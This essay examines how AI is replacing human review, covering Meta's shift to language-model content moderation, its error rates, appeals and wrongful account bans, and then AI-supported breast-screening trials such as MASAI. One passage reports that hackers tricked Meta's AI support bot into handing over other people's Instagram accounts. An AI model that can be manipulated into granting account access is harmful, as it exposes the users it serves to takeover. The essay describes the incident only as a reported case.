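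Meta's announcement again gave a timeline of "the next few years", but the work moved much faster. The Financial Times reported that by June language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026 (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Some employees warned that Meta was moving too fast, with too little oversight. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, read the target as covering nearly every decision about posts and ads, but other accounts of the same Financial Times story limit it to certain types of content.

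The only estimate of the savings is vague. Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A saving of $2 billion would be about 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta reported for 2025. It's unclear whether the insiders' estimate subtracts the cost of running the language models, let alone the cost of dealing with their mistakes. Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the change and cites quality instead.

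### What is known about the error rates

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement to the Guardian that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. These averages are Meta's main evidence, but the company has not said how many posts it tested, in which languages and categories, or how often the human reviewers were wrong. A 13% reduction would prevent 26 mistakes in every thousand decisions if the reviewers were wrong 20% of the time, but fewer than three if they were wrong 2% of the time.

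It is also unclear whether "mistakes" covers only harmless posts that Meta removed or also harmful ones that it left up. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it does better than current methods. The experts' answers are probably treated as correct, and the model is probably measured against ordinary reviewers. Many of these reviewers work for contractors and have a daily quota, so some of the 13% may come from how little time they had.

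Mistakes can also fall on average while rising for some users. Suppose human reviewers make 45,000 mistakes in widely used languages and 5,000 in less common ones. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second makes 36,000 and 7,500. The total falls by 13%, from 50,000 to 43,500. Employees told the Guardian that the new systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Both claims may well be true, since a system can work in a language but perform poorly in it.

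Some of Meta's results are much better than the average. In an early test, its AI found more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. If the overall improvement is only 13%, the models presumably do much worse in other categories, which Meta hasn't named.

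Meta gave the same two percentages in June and in November. According to heise online, Meta was telling staff in June to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for this work. It would be a coincidence if both models beat people by exactly the same margins, so the November figures may not be new.

Results from the live platforms are more informative than the tests. Meta measures the share of its removals that were correct, which it calls enforcement precision. In the third quarter of 2025, this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% to about 8% while language models were taking over half of the reviews. This is evidence against a general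 decline in the accuracy of Meta's removals.

Precision doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed, and Meta doesn't say whether it covers disabled accounts. Meta also estimates prevalence, or how much harmful content remains on its platforms. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models. But *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, had said that Meta was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

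According to the March report, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, or wrongly flagged posts, for a "very brief period" at the end of 2025. Human reviewers make most of their mistakes one at a time and for different reasons, but a software fault can repeat the same mistake across thousands of accounts at once. The appeals then arrive together, much as Waymo's requests for help did during the blackout.

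### How fewer mistakes can leave more of them standing

The number of mistakes that users have to live with depends on both the first decision and the appeal:

*mistakes left = wrong first decisions × (1 − correction rate)*

The correction rate here is the share of wrong decisions that appeals put right. Suppose people make 1 million decisions and get 50,000 wrong. Appeals correct 60% of these, so 20,000 remain. AI then takes over and makes 43,500 mistakes, 13% fewer. But the company has also automated its appeals, which now correct only 40% of mistakes. That leaves 26,100 mistakes, 6,100 more than before.

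| First decisions | Correction rate | Wrong at first | Wrong after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| AI | 40% | 43,500 | 26,100 |
| AI | 54% | 43,500 | about 20,000 |
| AI | 60% | 43,500 | 17,400 |

With these numbers, users gain only if appeals still correct more than 54% of the mistakes. They gain most if the company uses AI for the first decision and keeps appeals as good as they were.

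Having people review 100,000 appeals at $1 each would cost $100,000. If this raised the correction rate from 40% to 60%, it would correct another 8,700 mistakes, at about $11.50 each. Few people would pay that to restore a comment under a holiday photo, but it is trivial compared with the value of an account that supports a business. A sensible company would therefore reserve its human reviewers for appeals about accounts, which is roughly what Meta promised in March.

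However, the example may be unfair to Meta. Most people don't bother to appeal, so 60% is probably much too high for ordinary posts. If appeals reviewed by people corrected fewer than 13% of mistakes, AI that made 13% fewer mistakes would leave users better off even if the company abolished appeals. The example also leaves out the extra violations that AI finds. Users benefit when AI removes a scam before they see it, whatever happens to appeals.

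### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's experience early in the Covid-19 pandemic suggests how low the real correction rate can be. With many of its reviewers at home, the company let software remove more videos without a human check. It accepted that some harmless videos would be taken down, and it usually did not give uploaders a strike for videos removed this way.

From April to June 2020, YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos, up from about 6.1 million in the previous three months, according to its transparency report. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the number of videos reinstated on appeal rose from about 41,000 to 161,000. The success rate of appeals rose from about a quarter to about half, which suggests that the software was making many more mistakes than the usual mixture of software and people. In September, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back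 human moderators.

Even then, fewer than 3% of the removals led to an appeal. Suppose 10% of the videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020 were harmless, close to the share Meta later measured on its own platforms. YouTube would then have wrongly removed 610,000 videos, and its 41,000 reinstatements would have corrected about 7% of those errors. When appeals correct so few errors, the accuracy of the first decision matters far more than the quality of the appeals.

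People who lose a whole account have much more reason to appeal, so the correction rate could be high if somebody competent read the appeals. Poor handling of those appeals also does more damage. YouTube's decision to withhold strikes helped because its software could then make many more mistakes about videos without closing many more accounts.

### When software answers the appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud. She appealed. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin (2026) retells the case from the New York Times in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* and describes the rejection as automated.

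Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then disabled them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

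Meta replied that its older tools, not the new systems, had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. If so, these bans are not evidence of how accurate the language models are. But the users also complained about what happened after the bans. An appeals process has to catch mistakes whichever program made them, and it may be even more necessary with the older tools.

Human reviewers can also make wrong decisions. Slashdot summarises a BBC report about a man who spent a month appealing against an Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked his case and upheld the ban. Instagram later restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong, then banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. For appeals like this one, adding people raises the correction rate only if they have the time and authority to disagree with the first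 decision.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies in Portugal, does not allow platforms to decide appeals by automated means alone. If software refused Hanson's appeal without human involvement, Meta may have broken the law. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. These figures don't give the correction rate, because they leave out wrong removals that nobody appeals.

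Several Meta employees described the effects of the cuts to the Guardian in November 2026. One spoke of "skeleton teams", and some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another employee had tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. An employee said that users with a complicated case now struggle to reach someone who can help, even if they know somebody at the company. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can appeal.

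Few figures are available to compare with these accounts. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But the totals are tiny for platforms with billions of users, and they may have risen partly because more people had heard of the group.

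Automated support can also create new exceptions. In March, Meta launched an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and explain appeal options, typically in under five seconds. Two months later, hackers tricked its support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000. A person at a help desk can fall for the same trick, but once hackers find one that works on a chatbot, they can repeat it thousands of times.

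Some users go to court instead. In Brazil, CTRL+Z, an organisation that takes such cases, accuses Meta of delaying even when judges order it to restore an account. Its litigation director, Luã Cruz, told LatAm Journalism Review that Meta often complies only when the fines exceed the cost of ignoring the order (*Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*). Cruz opposes Meta in these cases, so his account may be one-sided. Still, every such case shifts the burden of handling an exception from Meta to a public court and to the user, who has to pay for a lawyer or find a journalist.

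### A protest and an election

Some appeals are of little use unless they are decided within hours. On 17 October 2026, No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held events around the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 pm Eastern time, when the events were at their height, Meta took down the coalition's Instagram account. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and No Kings could not post again until after 5 pm, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

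Meta called the suspension an error. That evening, its spokesperson Andy Stone blamed automated systems that react when an account posts, shares or comments unusually often. The next day he said instead that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that the company's "automated protections" had wrongly acted against the account. This sounds like a defence against data harvesting, so the language models that review posts may not have been involved. The change of explanation suggests that staff needed a day to find out why the software had suspended the account.

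In Brazil, an election court forced Meta to put people back into part of the process. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained in October that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. One example was an automatic translation that turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The campaign also alleged that Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, it gave Meta 24 hours to prove it was complying or face double the daily fine, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026).

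Meta listed 17 measures in its reply. Savarese (2026) reported in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* that one was a dedicated team of human reviewers for the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. If software blocked or limited one of these accounts, a person would review the decision within two hours. Meta denied any bias and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff on 25 October, and as of early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

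With this promise, Meta restored a small amount of the oversight it had been cutting. The review must cost little, because although someone has to be on duty at all hours, two campaigns' advertising accounts can't produce many cases. It doesn't cover ordinary posts, so it would not have helped with the alleged limits on sharing Lula's posts. Meta did not promise the same review to other advertisers, and extending it to all of them would use up much more of the money Meta saves by cutting oversight.

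Two hours can also be too long. Meta restored the No Kings account faster than that, but the coalition still lost the middle of its most important afternoon. A person would have to review the account before the suspension takes effect to protect it at such a moment. Meta could probably afford this for a list of prominent political accounts during elections, but the list would give politicians a safeguard that shopkeepers and journalists don't have.

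The fine can't have worried Meta much. The company takes in $201 billion a year, or $98,000 about every fifteen seconds. It seems more likely that Meta replied quickly because a court case during an election brings bad publicity and the risk of stronger orders. Wallace reports that federal prosecutors in Brazil filed a separate civil suit over takedowns on 21 October.

### The moderators who remain

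Other platforms have been cutting moderators too. In February 2025, TikTok laid off dozens from its trust and safety staff of 40,000, according to the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation*. It later announced plans to cut hundreds more in the United Kingdom, along with jobs in South and South-East Asia. X, formerly Twitter, had halved its number of moderators in the European Union since 2023, to 1,486. Telus, a contractor that moderated content for Meta, cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona.

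Those figures come from a 2025 Bloomberg report, which The Star reprinted as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. Bloomberg also interviewed 13 moderators about working with AI, and all but one said the tools made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and her team no longer looked at them. A TikTok moderator from Nigeria, whom the report calls Kevin, said the AI failed up to 70% of the time. In one video of a car's dashboard, the AI flagged the low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres an hour.

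Kevin has to correct such errors and add detailed labels, which leaves him less time for urgent cases. He suspects his corrections are training the system that will replace him. These are workers' own estimates from 2025, about tools that threatened their jobs, and the models have improved a great deal since then. The reports of extra work are more credible than the exact percentages.

Wrongful removals also create work. Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for a Meta contractor, said that some of the AI's removals made no sense and that the resulting appeals "created more work", while his daily quota stayed the same. Reviewers in that position can keep up only by spending less time on each case, which will lower the catch rate. An employer that counts the first reviews AI takes over, but not the appeals AI causes, will therefore overestimate its savings on wages.

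A serious argument for the cuts is that content moderation can be a terrible job. Moderators watch killings, mutilations and the abuse of children, often for low pay. "We are depressed. Real depression," Kevin said. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Much of the harm from human review never shows up in a platform's accounts, because moderators and their families bear it. Replacing reviewers with software removes some of that harm.

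Meta says its AI will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content. TikTok reports that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking or graphic content as its software dealt with more of them. That greatly reduces what the workforce as a whole has to watch, but the effect on each moderator depends on how many remain. If a company also cuts its moderators by 60%, each one who stays will remove as many graphic videos as before.

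## Breast screening in Sweden with fewer human readings

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger than the evidence for Meta's saving, which is mainly two percentages from Meta itself. In a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women, software scored each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The number of readings fell by about 44%, with no sign that more cancers were missed. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial removed only second opinions.

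### Two readers or one

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Each can clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries struggle to staff double reading, and the UK has nearly a third fewer radiologists than it needs.

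The trial, called MASAI, ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Half the women had ordinary double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they looked at the image unaided first and then with the program's marks on suspicious spots. They were also told to recall women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same radiologists read scans from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

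The scores distinguished well between women at high and low risk of cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% had a scan that scored 10, and these scans accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 accounted for six. The trial therefore removed second readings mostly from scans that were very unlikely to show cancer.

### What the trial found

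The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. Screening either missed them or took place before they were detectable. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If one reader misses cancers that two would have caught, interval cancers should rise. The final figures come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of readings, cancers and recalls come from Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*.

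| | AI, mostly one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

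MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether a new method is at most a little worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lighter workload. The AI group had 12% fewer, but with so few interval cancers the true difference could plausibly be between 35% fewer and 18% more. The new method passed because 18% is below the 20% limit, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%. An 18% rise would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and whether that is acceptable is a value judgement.

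Some reports claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but an expert panel points out in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that this difference was not statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity was significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused trouble.

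MASAI also does not show that the second reader had become useless, because the AI group had both fewer readings and new software, and no group had the software and two readers for every scan. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. One radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists with AI found 269 (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*), so a second reader may still add about 3% more detected cancers. A programme that brings in AI and drops a reader at the same time can therefore improve on its past results and still miss some cancers that it could have found by keeping the second reader.

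### How much time it saves

MASAI counted readings but did not time them. As an illustration, 100,000 scans need 200,000 readings with two readers each, or 112,000 after a 44% cut. If each reading took 45 seconds, the cut would save 1,100 hours. That saving would disappear if the remaining readings took 79% longer, about 80 seconds each.

Forty-five seconds is close to the average time radiologists take in practice. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, used timings of 438,484 readings in Norway's screening programme. They left out readings of more than ten minutes, because the radiologist had probably been interrupted, and found an average of 41 seconds and a median of 25.

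The scans left for human readers are harder on average, but this can't cancel the saving by itself. Under the MASAI rule, two radiologists still read the riskiest scans, and only the easier ones lose their second reading. If each of those second readings would have taken 40 seconds instead of 45, the programme saves about 980 hours instead of 1,100. The saving would shrink much further only if the software slowed readers down, perhaps because they stop to check its marks, or if sole readers took more care because nobody else will read the scan. There is little evidence on either effect. One laboratory study, which the European Society of Breast Imaging cites in *ESR Essentials*, found almost no difference in reading time, with 146 seconds a case without AI and 149 with it.

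Consensus meetings didn't reduce the time saved either. In the interim analysis, there were 1,584 meetings in the AI group and 1,576 in the other group, although Lång and colleagues had worried that sole readers would refer more scans out of anxiety.

Recalls matter more, because each one takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, according to Hovda and colleagues. MASAI's AI group had a slightly higher recall rate, 2.09% against 1.94%. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it adds 150 recalls per 100,000 women and offsets 150 of the 1,100 hours saved. In Norway, where radiologists recall 3.2% of women, replacing one of the two readers with AI would save nothing overall if the rate rose to about 4.8%. In Denmark, recalls fell by about a fifth and reading by a third after the screening programme introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast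 screening*. These figures compare different periods, so other changes may have contributed.

Any saving that remains after all this is a small part of a radiologist's working time. Norway's breast radiologists spend only 9% of their time reading screening mammograms, and the rest on recalled women, patients with symptoms and other work. Replacing one reader on every scan would cut this share to 4.5%, freeing the equivalent of 3.3 full-time radiologists in the whole country.

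### What the software costs

In Lyth and colleagues' model of Swedish screening, the software licence costs €1.90 per scan and a radiologist's reading costs €2.70, so the licence pays for itself only if the software removes more than about 0.7 readings per scan. The model's main version followed a hospital in Linköping that still double-reads the riskiest 30% of scans, which removes 0.7 readings per scan. For 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, the licence cost €20,840 and saved €20,703 in readings. With MASAI's rule, screening became €5,394 cheaper, or about 32 cents a scan.

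Even those 32 cents depend on how fast radiologists read. The €2.70 assumes 29 readings an hour, but a radiologist who takes 45 seconds per reading completes 80 an hour. The table applies the model's prices to the 88,000 readings saved in the example.

| What a reading costs | Saved on 88,000 readings | After a €190,000 licence |
|---|---|---|
| €0.99 (80 an hour at €79) | €86,900 | −€103,100 |
| €2.72 (29 an hour at €79) | €239,700 | €49,700 |
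| €4.80 (bought from an outside company) | €422,400 | €232,400 |

The same 44% cut therefore loses money for a hospital with fast readers but saves a good deal for one that sends its scans out. The true cost of an in-house reading probably lies between the first two rows, because timings from the screen leave out breaks and the minutes between cases. A hospital that can't recruit radiologists may still accept a loss, because the hours saved are worth more to it than it would pay for them.

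The software also needs monitoring and adjustment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system silently alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. In the first two weeks it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, two to three times as many as the first human reader. After they adjusted it, one screening service's rate fell to 6.7%, but the other's was still 10%. If the AI had been live, radiologists would have had to review those extra flags. New X-ray machines or software updates can cause similar drift, so someone has to keep checking for it.

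Hill and Roadevin (2026) include such costs for Britain in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*. They allow £3.89 per scan for computer systems, governance and staff oversight, nearly twice the £2.02 licence. The Swedish programme in the second row of the table would lose money if it spent a similar amount per scan on these. Yet Hill and Roadevin find that replacing one reader with AI saves £31 per woman over her lifetime, while adding AI and keeping both readers costs £73 more.

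The result seems to be better mainly because they put the staff cost of a reading at £25.11, more than ten times the Swedish figure. That would pay for roughly twenty minutes of a radiologist's time at the average salary they use. The figure also covers disputed cases and temporary staff, but it is hard to reconcile with readings that take under a minute. If the true cost is nearer the Swedish one, most of the £31 may disappear.

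### More cancers to treat

Lyth and colleagues also predict that AI will save €59,320 per 1,000 women once cancer treatment is included. Almost all of this saving comes from assuming that the additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, which are more advanced and cost more to treat. In their model, interval cancers fall by about half.

MASAI has since tested that assumption. Its published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 would have gone undetected until the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer two years early can save a life, but treating one that would have stayed harmless shifts a burden to the patient, who goes through surgery or radiotherapy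 for no benefit.

Hernstrom and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and overtreatment is most likely for these cancers. But about half of the 23 were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Cancers that were simply found early should be missing from the next screening rounds, so the results of those rounds will show how many there were.

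Treating the additional cancers costs much more than is saved on reading. The Swedish model puts the first year of treatment at about €12,700, so 120 more diagnoses per 100,000 women cost €1.5 million. Some of this money would have been spent later anyway, and some of it prevents more expensive treatment. In another model, *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, AI is not cost-effective at its current price. The model predicts 21% more non-invasive cancers and a cost of $303,279 for each additional year of life in full health.

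A hospital that added the software and kept both readers would also have these treatment costs, so they come from adding the software rather than from dropping the second reader. They still weaken any claim that the two changes together pay for themselves.

### When AI takes the second reader's place

In MASAI the software sorted and marked the scans, but only the radiologists made decisions. Other designs use the AI as the second reader. If its reading differs from the first reader's, people have to settle the difference, a step called arbitration in Britain.

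In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI system on past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with the AI's, and had 22 professionals work in pairs to arbitrate the results. Disputed cases rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every proposed recall.

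Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and estimated savings in reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a saving of only about a third at both. Kelly and colleagues also used this assumption, with scans from five screening services, and found a saving of 32%. A programme that expected to halve reading time by dropping half the readers would fall well short.

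However, this kind of dispute may take less time to settle than five readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live test in which AI flagged 1,345 additional scans for senior readers to review. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, often because an older mammogram showed the same harmless feature. The readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. If most disputes are that quick, the extra arbitration takes much less time than Warren and colleagues assumed.

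Arbitration also discarded some of the cancers the AI had found. Before arbitration, Google's system had flagged more than a quarter of the cancers that were diagnosed only later, either between screening rounds or at the next screening. After arbitration, the human and AI team caught about 8% of them, which was not clearly more than two human readers caught. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer, though in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. They also rightly overruled it 2,307 times. Readers who face so many false alarms will dismiss some of the true ones, so a hospital that pays for a more sensitive system may not get earlier diagnoses.

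### Scans that nobody reads

The next step is to let software clear the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women that compared this approach with standard double reading. The software cleared the scans it classed as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

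But the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. The whole increase came from ordinary mammograms, where the rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. If each recall takes an hour, 1,300 more recalls per 100,000 women would use up most of the roughly 1,550 hours saved on reading, again assuming 45 seconds a scan. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers, recalls stayed level and the workload fell just as much. So the saving from this design may depend on whether a clinic uses ordinary mammography or tomosynthesis.

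Every woman in the Spanish trial also had the standard double reading, so nobody's diagnosis depended on the software alone. If MASAI had relied on the software alone for scans that scored 1 to 7, screening would have missed six of 244 cancers and avoided 30,464 readings and 259 recalls. At Lyth and colleagues' price of €371 a recall, and 45 seconds a reading, those six cancers cost about €21,000 each to find. Many health services would pay that. Some of the recalled women had reported a symptom such as a lump, which the software could not take into account, so a clinic without readers would need another way to identify them.

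Hill and Roadevin estimate that using AI alone for every scan would save £160 per woman, by far the largest saving in their comparison. However, its effect on health is uncertain and could plausibly range from harm to benefit. In their model, replacing one reader with AI saves less money but prevents more deaths, 39 per 100,000 women compared with 10 for AI alone.

Autonomous reporting has gone further with chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested such a system on the past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The system flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but at that level of caution it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or under 8% of all the X-rays. More than 99%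 of screening mammograms show no cancer, so software has far more normal images to clear in screening than in a hospital where most patients are already ill.

### Tired readers and trusting ones

Fewer readings might also improve the ones that remain, if radiologists are less tired. In a 2010 study by the imaging researcher Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues, 40 radiologists looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day's work and once after. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The English mammogram readers mentioned earlier showed no such loss over long runs of scans, but those runs lasted part of a day, so both results may be right.

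Whether AI reduces fatigue depends on what the hospital does with the time it saves. The only large survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), covered 6,726 radiologists in China and found burnout in 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Liu and colleagues adjusted for other differences. But they surveyed radiologists at only one point in time, and overworked departments may be the most eager to buy AI. The survey also covered radiology in general, where AI often adds many marks to check and seldom removes a reading.

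Readers can trust the software too much as well as too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists got around 80% right when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The researchers planted far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so the experiment shows how strongly people can be swayed but is little evidence of how often this happens.

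MASAI was designed to make use of this influence. Lång and colleagues expected that a low score would make readers less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. The results suggest that this worked, at least for the twenty months of the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that people may rely on the software more once it has a good record. This would be hardest to notice in the low-risk scans, which were each read by a single radiologist. Radiologists found one cancer per 1,000 of these scans, so someone who reads 5,000 of them a year would see about five. A radiologist who had stopped looking carefully could go a long time without finding out. Separately, any long search for rare events may reduce attention, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Clinics could test whether radiologists rely too much on the software by adding old scans with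 known cancers and misleadingly low scores to the list.

The trial also relied on experienced radiologists, and a permanent programme would have to keep training new ones. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Under that rule, newcomers could read only from the double-reading list, which held about 7% of the scans and most of the cancers. That list is good practice for recognising cancer but not for recognising the healthy breasts that make up the rest of the job. Hospitals could train newcomers on stored scans, but they would have to pay for time from the senior radiologists whose hours the software was meant to save.

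## Radiologists, jurors and insurers

A hospital that removes a human reading also has to allow for lawsuits when the remaining reader misses something. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people blame a radiologist more for a missed finding if AI had flagged it and the radiologist looked only once. But the added liability probably costs around a dollar a scan, less than most second readings cost. Removing the last human reading is riskier, because the doctor may have no insurance cover.

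### When a radiologist contradicts the AI

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues asked 1,334 people to read a short account of a radiologist being sued. Of these, 652 read that the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about a missed cancer. Everyone then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or the family).

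Each case came in five versions, which the researchers assigned at random. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or had flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had missed the abnormality, they might read that 1% of the scans it clears are in fact abnormal (its false omission rate). If it had flagged the abnormality, they might read that half of its flags are false alarms (its false discovery rate). The table shows the share who sided with the plaintiff, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

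| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared much worse when the AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had missed it, this made no clear difference unless participants also learned how rarely the AI misses things.

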